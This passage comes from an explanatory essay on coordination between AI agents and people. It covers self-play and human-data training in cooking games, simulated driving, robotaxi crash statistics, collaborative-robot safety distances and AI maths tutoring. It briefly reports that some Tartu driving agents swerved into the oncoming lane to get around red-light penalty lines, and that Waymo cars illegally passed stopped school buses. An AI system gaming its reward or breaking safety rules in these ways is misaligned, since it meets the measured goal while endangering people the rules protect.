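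The test partners came from the same process as the partners in nested training, which gave agents trained that way an advantage. But the method also did well with people. Twenty-five participants each played ten games with the NestRL agent and ten with a PACE agent trained in the usual way. They succeeded in 79.6% of the games with NestRL and 52.0% of those with PACE (p = .024). Their success rate rose over a series of games with NestRL and stayed flat with PACE.

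The problem with self-play seems to depend less on what a game leaves out. Biswas and colleagues also trained pairs of agents together in the salad kitchen. The agents succeeded in every game with their training partners, but in only about 19% of games with agents from other pairs. Even agents that had settled on the same salad often failed together.

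## Do the lessons hold for driving?

Like the cooks making salad, drivers have to work out who does what without talking. Researchers have also tried self-play and behaviour cloning at a larger scale in driving than in any other real task.

### A left turn as a coordination problem

Suppose a driver on the right-hand side of the road wants to turn left, there is no green arrow, and another car is coming the other way. Each driver can go or wait. The table shows how many seconds each driver might lose, with the turning driver's number first.

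| | Oncoming driver goes | Oncoming driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Turning driver goes | Crash | 0 / 5 |
| Turning driver waits | 5 / 0 | 10 / 10 |

A driver turning across traffic and the driver of an oncoming car both do well if exactly one of them waits, but each would prefer the other to wait. The law gives priority to the oncoming car. Its driver sometimes slows down anyway to let the other through, and the turning driver has to judge whether that is why the car is slowing.

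If a crash is as bad as losing 10,000 seconds, the driver should turn only if the chance that the oncoming car keeps coming is below about 0.1%. In the decision tree adapted from Carroll and colleagues, the agent should play safe only if a human error is more than 43% likely.

Driving also differs from Overcooked because drivers' interests can conflict. A driver who pushes into a queue gains by making others wait, which a cook never does. The turning driver may also have to watch a cyclist and a pedestrian, each with their own plans. The encounter lasts a few seconds, usually between strangers who won't meet again. The students who learned the MEP agent's route around Coordination Ring had time to adapt to it, but drivers have to rely on conventions they already know, though many of these are written into law.

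### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, wanted simulated drivers that could reach a destination safely and drive like people. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains nine-second traffic scenes recorded by cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. They trained the drivers on 200 scenes and tested them on 10,000 others.

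Each simulated car had eight seconds to get within two metres of the recorded vehicle's final position. It earned one point for arriving and nothing for keeping its distance or obeying traffic rules. If it hit another car or left the road, the simulator removed it.

The researchers trained a model to imitate how the recording cars drove, using about 30 minutes of data. They then trained agents by self-play with a penalty for deviating from that model's behavior, the method that Dizdarević and colleagues later used for their Hanabi proxies. The penalty had a weight of only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for the self-play objective.

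The table gives results for the unseen scenes. "Recorded traffic" means the agent controlled one vehicle while all the others repeated their recorded movements.

| Agent | Other traffic | Reached goal | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | Copies of itself | 85.7% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Plain self-play | Recorded | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with penalty | Copies of itself | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
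| Self-play with penalty | Recorded | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |
| Trained in recorded traffic, with penalty | Recorded | 72.7% | 11.9% | 11.4% |
| Clone | Recorded | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |

The better-known figures from the paper's abstract, a 93% success rate and a 3% collision rate, come from the 200 training scenes, with copies of the agent driving every car.

Plain self-play agents collided three times as often in recorded traffic as with copies of themselves, much as self-play agents in Overcooked and Hanabi failed with unfamiliar partners. The human-data penalty nearly halved the collisions in recorded traffic but did not bring them below the clone's rate. Agents trained directly in recorded traffic collided less often than those trained with the penalty, but they also reached their goal less often.

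These averages include many easy drives, since more than 70% of the recorded paths never cross another vehicle's. When paths did cross in the training scenes, plain self-play agents collided 40% to 65% of the time. For agents trained with the penalty, the collision rate stayed within about 5 to 8 percentage points of their rate when driving with copies of themselves.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with a much faster simulator. Its agents trained for 20 billion steps, compared with about 140 million in the 2024 study. Plain self-play agents collided in 2.7% of tests in recorded traffic, down from 27.3%. This suggests that much of the original failure came from too little training, though the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2024 tests put the agent in a randomly chosen vehicle, for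 which the data is noisier, while the new ones put it in the recording car.

Thirty minutes of human data still reduced the share of tests in which the agent caused a collision, from 2.1% to 0.7%. Using 30 hours of data brought no further improvement. Crashes also became less severe. Among the plain self-play agents' collisions, 23.3% involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, compared with 2.0% for agents with the penalty.

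The agents with the penalty left the road more often, though (1.4% of tests, up from 0.6%), so the share of tests completed without either problem barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%. They also drove much more slowly, taking 64 steps on average instead of 38. Some of the improvement may therefore come from driving more slowly rather than driving as people expect. Training a plain self-play agent with a penalty for speed would help separate the two effects.

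### Why did self-play work in Gigaflow?

A year after Cornelisse and Vinitsky's study, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reported excellent results without human driving data. In its simulator, Gigaflow, one neural network controls all the road users, up to 150 per map, including cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. The network trained for 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, or about 9,500 years, on eight maps that the simulator randomly stretched, skewed and flipped.

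The same agent then beat the best specialised systems on three established driving tests, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without practising on them. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers examined each collision and judged that the agent could have avoided only five. In the rest, either a simulated car did something the agent couldn't avoid, such as swerving into it, or the scene began with the agent already in a collision, typically with a pedestrian.

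Scale alone doesn't seem to explain the difference from Overcooked. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained self-play drivers for 100 billion steps and tested them along the way. The drivers almost never caused collisions with copies of themselves, but they caused about ten times as many in traffic controlled by a simple rule-based program. More training did not steadily reduce those collisions. Gigaflow trained for ten times as long, so a late improvement remains possible.

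Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's varied rewards instead. Each simulated road user gets points for reaching its goal and staying in its lane, and loses them for collisions, harsh braking and running red lights. The simulator draws the weights at random, so some drivers are cautious, others are willing to run a red light, and a few drive against traffic. An agent knows its own weights but not anyone else's, so it can't assume a car approaching a junction will stop. This has a similar effect to the varied partners in Fictitious Co-Play, and the random weights work much like the hidden preferences in HSP.

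Separate rewards may also help. Two Overcooked cooks who share a reward can come to depend on each other for every soup. A simulated driver earns nothing when another car arrives, so it has no reason to help that car and little reason to expect its help. But this can't be the main explanation, because Cornelisse and Vinitsky's drivers also had separate rewards, and over a quarter of them crashed in recorded traffic.

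### Who gives way in Tartu?

The case for traffic rules comes from an attempt to build a similar system for a real city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents with randomly weighted rewards on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put the agents in a real car. They did not penalise agents for crossing the lines where a side road has to give way. Tartu has many more yield signs than stop signs, and a car facing a yield sign should stop only if someone is coming.

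The researchers then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, timed so that the cars would collide if neither changed speed. The agents never crashed. But in 59% of the encounters, the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the lines from the agents changed what happened in only one encounter, so the agents had apparently learned their own way of deciding who goes first.

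The agents' rule, like the cooks' habit of circling the kitchen clockwise, works as long as everyone follows it. A human driver on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait, and one on the side road would be surprised to see the main-road car stop. Sisask and colleagues' tests don't show how often such a mismatch would cause a crash, because agents drove both cars.

Including a rule in the reward only helps if the reward captures the rule properly. The Tartu project simulated traffic lights as coloured lines across the lane entering a junction and penalised agents for crossing a red one. Some agents learned to swerve into the oncoming lane and drive around the line. Gigaflow's agent very rarely ran red lights in the same CARLA tests, even though, as far as Sisask and colleagues could tell, the two projects modelled the lights in much the same way.

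The Tartu agents were also far smaller than Gigaflow's and trained on far less driving. The one that was better at avoiding collisions had a tenth of the parameters and 57 years of simulated driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. It scored 29 on the main CARLA test, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. More training might have fixed some of its faults, but it probably wouldn't have fixed the rule about who gives way, because agents that already avoid every collision among themselves gain little by switching to the human rule.

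### Traffic that cannot react

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests in which the other drivers were recordings or simple programs. A recorded car can't react to the agent, so it may hit an agent that pulls out in front of it when a real driver might have slowed down. This makes the agent look worse than it is. A recording can also make the agent look better than it is. If the recorded driver slowed to let the original car merge, the agent will get the same gap, even if a real driver would have closed it on seeing how the agent approached.

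Cornelisse and colleagues partly correct for the first error by separately counting the collisions that the agent caused. They also found that agents can learn to do well in this particular test. Agents trained in recorded traffic caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of such tests, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of tests in which copies of themselves drove all the cars.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that their agent drove among recorded human drivers, but this is only partly true of the tests they used. In nuPlan and Waymax, versions of a program called the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars. In Waymax, these cars followed the recorded drivers' paths but set their own speed. The basic version does this with one formula:

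acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it aims for, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s* the gap it aims to keep. The constants a and δ determine how strongly the car accelerates and how its acceleration decreases near the target speed. As the gap s shrinks towards s*, the last term approaches 1 and the car stops accelerating, then brakes. Cars that follow this equation react only to whatever is ahead of them. They can't wave someone through or predict that a car edging forward is about to turn.

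The nuPlan test is also a weak test of coordination because, as Distelzweig and colleagues show, a rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions scores 92 out of 100 on it. They selected 1,000 scenes with crossing paths, dense traffic and blocked lanes, and tested several planners there with their own scoring method. The lane-following planner scored 24 with rule-based traffic and 21 with recorded traffic, while a self-play agent scored 47 and 39. Self-play therefore seems to teach some useful negotiation, though the agent does even better when the other traffic drives the way it does.

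Gigaflow's most impressive-sounding figure, more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, comes from self-play. The same network controlled every road user, with settings that put safety first, so the test included no unfamiliar drivers. The paper compares the figure with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, but this is weak evidence of how the agent would do among those drivers.

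Tests with recorded traffic can still reveal when an agent drives in ways people wouldn't expect, but they can't show that it coordinates with other drivers, because recorded drivers don't respond to it. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest having agents drive alongside people in virtual reality, which would be much closer to the Overcooked studies with human participants.

### Scoring realism

Simulated drivers that behaved and reacted like people would be better test partners than recordings. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public competition to build such drivers. It defines realism as matching the full range of human behaviour, so a program that always predicts the most typical driver should not win.

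*UniMM* (2025) describes a test in which a program receives one second of a recorded scene and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring uses those versions to estimate how likely the recorded behaviour was. If the real driver braked, the program does well on that measure when most of the simulated drivers braked too, and badly when none of them did.

The three groups of measures cover movement, such as speed and turning rate; interaction, including collisions and the distance to the nearest object; and the map, such as whether a car leaves the road. The final score is a weighted average. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the organisers change the measures and weights every year, and that the 2025 version added traffic-light violations. The 2023 winner scored 0.5168, according to *Multiverse Transformer*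 (2023), but that score isn't comparable with later ones.

In July 2026, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* listed a score of 0.3985 on the 2025 version for a program that kept every vehicle at a constant velocity, and 0.7855 for SMART-R1, a leading imitation method. Even perfect imitation would not score 1, because human drivers are unpredictable. Distelzweig and colleagues scored the actual recordings on the 2024 version and got 0.80, so the best programs are probably close to the maximum.

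Gigaflow's agent scored 0.62 on the version its designers used. In Cornelisse and colleagues' study, plain self-play scored 0.680, self-play with 30 minutes of human data scored 0.725, and an imitation model trained on the whole dataset scored 0.755. Yet in recorded traffic, the imitation model caused more than twice as many collisions (1.6%) as the self-play agent given 30 minutes of human data (0.7%). Similarly, the Hanabi clone predicted people's moves better than any other agent but was the worst partner.

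Simulated drivers with a high realism score may still react unrealistically to a car that drives differently from the one in the recorded scenes. If a new agent merges more abruptly, for example, the recordings don't show how people would have responded.

### What the crash figures can show

Robotaxis provide evidence from real traffic. Waymo (2026) compared crashes during its driverless cars' first 220 million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas over the same period. It reports that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The counts for both groups include crashes regardless of fault.

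Waymo has since published mileage up to June 2026 for five areas, totalling about 271 million miles. It calculates that over that distance its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. These two figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 at the human rate. Three is a small number, but if the human rate is right, the reduction would be at least about 85% even allowing for chance.

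Waymo does these calculations itself, and the result depends on choosing a suitable human crash rate for comparison. It uses rates for surface streets, which avoids comparing city driving with motorways. A peer-reviewed analysis of 56 million miles found 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. That result is the most relevant to the left turn, because intersections are where drivers most often have to settle who goes first.

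The figures are strong evidence that driverless cars can operate safely among people. They don't show which training method made this possible, because they measure the whole service, including sensors, maps and remote staff. They also don't fully measure coordination. A car can avoid a crash at a junction because it judges the other driver correctly, because it waits until the road is empty, or because the other driver makes room for it. The result is the same in all three cases, much as a team in Cramped Room could do well because the person made up for an idle agent.

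Counting crashes regardless of fault partly addresses this problem. If a robotaxi braked so unexpectedly that people often drove into it, those crashes would appear in its record, though delays and near misses would not.

### Passing a school bus

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its signals on. By the time Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025, Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes of school buses that school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted about two dozen cases by January.

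Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the recall. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that passed a bus picking up pupils on the morning of 12 January. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The NTSB added another case, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

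Waymo's chief safety officer replied that none of the incidents known in January had involved a collision, and that he was confident the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He may be right, but the two dozen cases can't show that unless we also know how many stopped buses the cars met and how often human drivers pass a stopped bus.

In any case, a lack of collisions doesn't refute the complaint. The rule exists because a child may step out from behind the bus, and a driver who passes ten buses without hitting anyone has still broken it ten times. Crash rates don't record these violations, just as a score in Overcooked wouldn't record that a cook had reached across someone's pot.

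The self-play simulators cannot represent such a rule. Gigaflow's agents receive the size, position, direction and speed of nearby vehicles, along with stop lines and traffic lights. To them, a school bus with its stop arms out is a large stationary vehicle. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present overtaking a vehicle that unexpectedly stops as a sign of good driving, which it usually is, but not in this case.

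Directions from police would cause the same difficulty. An officer who waves cars through a red light changes the rule at one junction for a few minutes. Sisask and colleagues' agents don't receive a label that separates people from vehicles, so they would treat the officer as a small obstacle. At an emergency scene, a car may have to work out which of several people is in charge and drive somewhere it normally shouldn't. Adding more simulated traffic wouldn't teach an agent to do any of this, because its observations don't include the necessary information. *SHRED* (2026) makes the mix of road users more realistic by giving cars, pedestrians and cyclists their own rewards and ways of moving, but it doesn't give any of them the authority to change the rules.

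Robotaxi companies can ask a person to help with unusual situations, but that person can also make mistakes. In the January case, an error by remote assistance allowed the car to pass the bus, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB calls its findings preliminary, so "determines" in the headline is too strong. If the findings are confirmed, the failure involved both the car's driving and its coordination with the remote helper.

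People also break local rules, so a car can't rely on everyone following them. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a pupil near an elementary school. SMDP's *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that early police information indicated the child had entered the road outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. The school district said the child was safe.

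### When people learn how the car drives

Two strangers at a junction will probably never meet again, but robotaxis in a fleet that run the same software drive in much the same way. Someone who encounters twenty of them in a month is in effect meeting the same partner twenty times and can learn how it drives, as the students could learn how the MEP agent played.

In the left-turn example, the turning driver should wait if there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the oncoming car won't stop. A human driver might be looking at a phone, so waiting is sensible. But if people learn that a driverless car practically always brakes in time, the risk falls below that threshold and turning in front of the car becomes worthwhile. Pedestrians could make the same calculation. The car would then spend more time braking for people, even though its own driving hadn't changed.

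An operator could respond by making its cars more assertive. In Gigaflow, this would only require changing the settings, because the same network can drive cautiously or aggressively. More caution does not always reduce crashes. When Distelzweig and colleagues tested three driving styles in rule-based traffic, the aggressive one collided most, but the cautious one collided slightly more often than the normal one. They suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can create dangerous situations.

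That experiment can't show which style would work best after a year on the same streets, because the rule-based drivers don't learn from one encounter to the next. Waymo's crash figures include people who have had time to learn, but they reflect both the car's driving and people's reactions to it. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to measure how people behave around the cars over time, for example by comparing the smallest gap they accept when turning in front of one with the smallest they accept in front of a human driver.

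## Do the lessons hold for robots that share space with people?

A robot in a kitchen or workshop may be within arm's reach of someone all day, whereas roads keep cars and pedestrians apart most of the time. In Overcooked, cooks who bump into each other only lose time, so *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* counts collisions per delivery as a measure of efficiency. In a real kitchen, a collision with a robot arm could injure someone, so the same count would also measure safety.

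### Leaving room to stop

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. In 2016, a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, added limits on force, pressure and speed for robots that work near people. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated much of this, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*.

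One way to meet these requirements is speed and separation monitoring. The robot must stay far enough from a person to stop before they touch, even if the person keeps walking towards it. The minimum distance is:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and S_s is the distance it travels while braking. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, v_h is set to 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

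Suppose a robot arm is moving towards someone at 1 metre per second. It reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.2 seconds. In those 0.3 seconds, the person can cover 48 cm. The arm travels 10 cm before it starts braking and another 10 cm while it brakes. With 10 cm for C and Z together, the arm has to stay at least 78 cm away.

The rule sets a speed limit that falls as the person gets closer. With the same brakes and margins, the arm could move at only about 0.5 metres per second when the person is 50 cm away, and it would have to stand still at 26 cm. Factories often simplify this into zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a version in which the robot runs at full speed while the person is in a green zone, slows down when they enter a yellow one and stops at a red one.

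Published calculations give distances of a similar size. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 80 cm for a small arm moving at 0.5 metres per second. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 23.6 cm for a larger arm moving at 5 metres per second, but that figure leaves out C and the error in the person's position, and assumes the arm can stop within 5 cm. An arm that slows at a constant rate from that speed in the 0.1 seconds allowed would travel 25 cm, which raises the total to about 44 cm.

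### Overcooked with a separation rule

If an Overcooked kitchen had squares 60 cm wide and cooks 40 cm wide, cooks in neighbouring squares would be 20 cm apart, and a robot cook with the brakes described above would have to stand still. With an empty square between them, they would be 80 cm apart and the robot could move at 1 metre per second.

This rule prevents many of the moves that earn points in the game. The robot couldn't step into a square just as its partner leaves it, follow its partner closely around Coordination Ring, or squeeze past them to reach a pot. In Cramped Room, it would spend much of the game waiting. An agent that scores well by weaving around its partner might do worse under the rule than a slower agent that keeps to its own side of the kitchen.

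Adding the rule after training would create another gap in the agent's state coverage, because the agent would keep halting in situations where it had always been able to move. It would be better to include the rule in training, so that the agent learns to plan routes that don't bring it so close.

Some jobs can't be done at a distance. A robot that carries a table with someone or washes their back needs another method, called power and force limiting. It allows contact as long as the robot can't transfer too much energy to the person. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how this also sets a maximum speed. If the body part behaves like a spring with stiffness k and can tolerate a force F, the limit is:

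v = F / √(μ × k), where 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

Here m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. If both are 10 kg, the stiffness is 20,000 newtons per metre and the permitted force is 100 newtons, the robot can work close to the person, but only at speeds up to about 0.32 metres per second.

ISO 10218 covers only industrial robots. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it excludes consumer robots for the home and service robots that deal with the public. It therefore wouldn't apply to a robot in a family kitchen, though the robot would need the same distance to stop there.

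The 2025 edition also requires designers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. That would include people getting in the robot's way to test it, as some participants in Carroll and colleagues' study seemed to do with the Overcooked agents.

### One accident in 10,000 runs

An average score can't show whether a robot is safe enough to use. Suppose a robot averages 200 points per run, with a standard deviation of 40, and a run that injures someone scores zero. If this happens once in 10,000 runs, it lowers the average by 0.02 points. In a study of 100 runs, chance alone would typically move the average by about 4 points, and the study would have a 99% chance of including no injuries.

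A factory with 20 of these robots, each doing 50 runs a day, could expect an injury every ten days and would have to stop using them.

Robotaxi companies can count injuries over millions of miles, but experiments with physical robots usually involve a few dozen runs, too few to estimate reliably how often the agent misjudges its partner. The separation rule doesn't need that estimate because it limits the robot's movement directly. It still depends on assumptions about how fast people move, and someone who runs at the robot at 3 metres per second could reach it before it stops.

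### Simulated homes with real people

Researchers can avoid the danger by simulating the robot and letting a real person control a simulated body. *Habitat 3.0* (2023), a simulator of furnished homes, lets people do this with a mouse and keyboard or a virtual reality headset. In its two tasks, the robot has to find and follow a person (social navigation) or tidy a home with them (social rearrangement). Robots trained there learned to follow simulated people safely and to save them time by splitting up the work.

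*PARTNR* (2024) extends this approach to 100,000 household tasks described in ordinary language. According to the survey *Multi-agent Embodied AI* (2025), the tasks are set in 60 houses with 5,819 different objects. Some tasks must be done in a certain order, and others require objects to end up in particular places. The survey reports that planners based on language models still performed worse than human collaborators.

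These tests improve on Overcooked because the homes are more varied and the jobs are closer to real housework. PARTNR's results suggest that planning and dividing up a long job are difficult even without physical danger. But a person who controls an avatar can't get hurt, so they may walk much closer to a simulated robot than they would to a real one. This makes the results weaker evidence about how people and robots share space than about how they divide work.

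### From virtual practice to real screws

*Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) reports an early test of whether teamwork practised in simulation carries over to a physical robot. In the task, a person places screws in three positions and an industrial robot called Abbie drills them. Some people like each screw drilled straight away, while others prefer to place all three first. The researchers recruited 36 people at MIT, who trained with a virtual Abbie that started with a plan they didn't like.

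One group used cross-training, in which teammates swap jobs. While the person placed screws, the robot updated its estimate of what they would do next. When the two swapped, the robot learned from the person how they wanted the drilling done. In the other group, the person always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad.

Everyone then worked with the real Abbie. To compare how smoothly the teams worked, the researchers used only the 20 participants who wanted to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the last one. In the cross-training group, the person and the robot moved at the same time for 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.2 seconds in the other group (p = .02). People in the cross-training group spent 7.2 seconds waiting for the robot, compared with 10.2 seconds in the other group (p = .04). The paper reports this as a 41% reduction in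 waiting, but the reduction is 29%, and 41% is how much longer the other group waited.

It is unclear how much of the benefit came from swapping roles, because a person who drills the screws also shows the robot exactly what they want, which is more informative than rating what it just did. The study also didn't test zero-shot coordination, since each person had already practised with a virtual version of the robot. It does show that habits formed in simulation can carry over to work with a physical robot, at least in a task with three screws.

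### A self-play agent on a real arm

Few studies have tested a method from zero-shot coordination research on a physical robot with people it has never worked with. The most direct test is in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), where a person and a robot arm take turns building a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each has a picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and neither has access to the other's picture.

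One version of the robot learned its policy through self-play. Another used a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to plan moves and talk with the person, while an ordinary program checked that each move was physically possible. A third version also estimated which picture the person had. Five graduate students worked with all three in random order. Their average trust score before the experiment was 68.6.

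| Robot's method | Participants who finished | Average steps | Average trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1 of 5 | 10.2, including abandoned attempts | 57.1 |
| Language model | 5 of 5 | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Language model that estimates the person's goal | 5 of 5 | 5.2 | 84.9 |

The four students who didn't finish with the self-play agent gave up in frustration. In simulation, the same kind of agent completed all ten games with a self-play partner, in an average of five steps, but none of ten with the language-model planner. Self-play agents in Overcooked and Hanabi also do well with each other and poorly with unfamiliar partners, and here the same problem appeared with a physical robot.

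Five people are too few to estimate how often self-play agents would fail in this task. The comparison also favoured the language model, because people could talk to it and ask what it was doing, while the self-play agent saw only the pieces and its own picture. A self-play agent that could talk might have frustrated people less. Still, the drop from ten successes out of ten to one out of five is large, and simulated games with an unfamiliar partner had predicted it.

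### Carrying things together

Training agents together can work much better when the partners hold the same object. In *Physical Contracts for Plug-Compatible Human-Humanoid Collaboration*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to move loads with a simulated partner. The partner followed a script in one version and was a second learning agent in the other. The researchers then replaced the simulated partner with a person, without further training.

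| Task | Scripted training partner | Learning training partner |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object into position | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Carrying through tight spaces | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Carrying a very long object | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

In total, the robot succeeded in 14 of 15 trials after training with a learning partner and 9 of 15 after training with a scripted one. This difference could be due to chance (p = .08, if the trials are independent), and the paper doesn't report how many people took part. But the simulations, which included far more trials, showed a similar pattern. Average success rates were 77% to 82% for three versions with learning partners and 56.5% for the scripted one. The simulated results also fit the finding from the salad kitchen that practice with fixed partners is poor preparation for partners who adapt.

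Agents trained together did well here, although the self-play agent in the building task did very badly. The difference is probably that the carriers had less to disagree about. A planner gives both carriers the same path for the load, and the trained policy only makes limited adjustments to how the robot walks and holds its end. If the person pulls left, the robot can see the load move left, whatever habits the two agents formed in training. *HA-DiPO* (2026) likewise paired a person with a carrying robot that had trained with another robot.

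The humanoid's controller stops its base when the measured clearance drops below 15 cm. The arm in the 78 cm example had to stay much farther away when moving at 1 metre per second, which shows why carrying needs limits on force as well as distance.

### Does the simulated person behave like a real one?

Researchers need a human proxy, or model of how people behave, before they can train a robot to work with people, but people behave differently once the robot is there. Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022) tackled this problem in *i-Sim2Real* with a robot that plays cooperative table tennis, trying to keep the rally going as long as possible.

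The researchers first recorded a person hitting balls across the table with no robot playing. From this, they built a model of the person's shots, consisting of 16 numbers that gave the range of positions, speeds and landing points. The robot trained in simulation against this model, then practised with the person. The researchers updated the model with the new shots and repeated the process. The person's shots changed a lot after the first round with the robot and less after the second.

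The final robots averaged 22 hits per rally. Their rallies were about 70% longer with beginners and 175% longer with intermediate players than those of a robot that had trained on the original proxy and then practised with the person for the same total time. The simpler method worked better for the one advanced player. When other people played with the robots, the robots trained with updated proxies kept about 70% of their performance, while the others kept 30%. Only five people took part, and four of them had co-written the paper.

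The physical tests also provide some evidence that simulation can identify the best agent. *R2HandoverSim* (2026) compares four methods for handing objects to people, and the one that did best in simulation also did best with real people. Three methods did better with people than in simulation. The fourth, which its designers had validated only in simulation, scored 66.2% there and 56.7% with people. Every handover took over three seconds longer in reality, because the simulator didn't include the time people need to look at the object, turn their wrist and grasp it.

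A fixed simulated body leaves out even simpler reactions, such as moving an arm. *GenPHRI* (2026) trained a robot in simulation to scratch people's arms, but the training didn't cover arm movement. The robot reached 79% of the targets on real people who kept their arm still and 63% when they moved it.

### What the grid leaves out

Overcooked agents can act faster than people, so *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) limited how often its agents could act. A robot's delays come from its cameras, computers and motors, so designers can't simply choose them. Abeyruwan and colleagues found that transfer from their simulator failed completely if it left out sensor delay. Delay also increases the distance the arm has to keep. In the 78 cm example, another 0.1 seconds of reaction time would add 26 cm.

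An Overcooked agent is given its partner's exact position, but a robot has to estimate it from sensor data. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) trained a humanoid in simulation for five kinds of interaction, including hugging. On the real robot, the depth camera lost the partner's outline whenever the robot moved, so the researchers estimated depth from ordinary colour images instead. The robot succeeded in 31 of 50 trials. Abbie and the load-carrying humanoid avoided much of this difficulty because they tracked the person with motion-capture systems, which most homes and workshops don't have. The robot in *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025) instead senses its partner through the forces on its own body, and the researchers tested it with 23 people.

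People also coordinate by looking and pointing. In a workshop, a glance at the next screw can work as a hint. Robots can learn to use such signals and then depend on them too much. In *HABIT* (2026), a robot that had learned to put food away by following a person's pointing waited when nobody was there to point.

Fear changes how people use the space they share with a robot. Some participants who had trained Abbie with ratings stood back while the real robot was moving. The two groups differed significantly in how close they kept their hands to it (p = .03), but not in how comfortable they said they were working near it. A model cloned from Overcooked players wouldn't stand back, because nothing in the game could hurt those players.

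Abeyruwan and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy for a human table tennis player also leaves out fatigue, so it draws its thousandth shot from the same range as its first. A tired person may return the ball more slowly or, in a workshop, take longer to notice a moving robot arm.

None of these experiments appears to have followed the same person and robot for weeks. The table tennis players came closest, with about 20 hours each for training and testing. Over a longer period, someone who stood back on the first day might lose their fear and start reaching past the arm. Under the separation rule, the robot would then stop more often and get less done, even if it had become easier to predict.

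## Do the lessons hold for teaching?

People who work beside a robot change as they get used to it, and its designers have to allow for that. But a tutor's purpose is to change the student, so the score the two achieve together can be a poor measure of the tutor.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, measured both the joint score and what students could do alone. They studied nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions, in which the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

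The classes differed only in how they practiced. Some had just their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window similar to ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints but not answers. Those instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes students usually make.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
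|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

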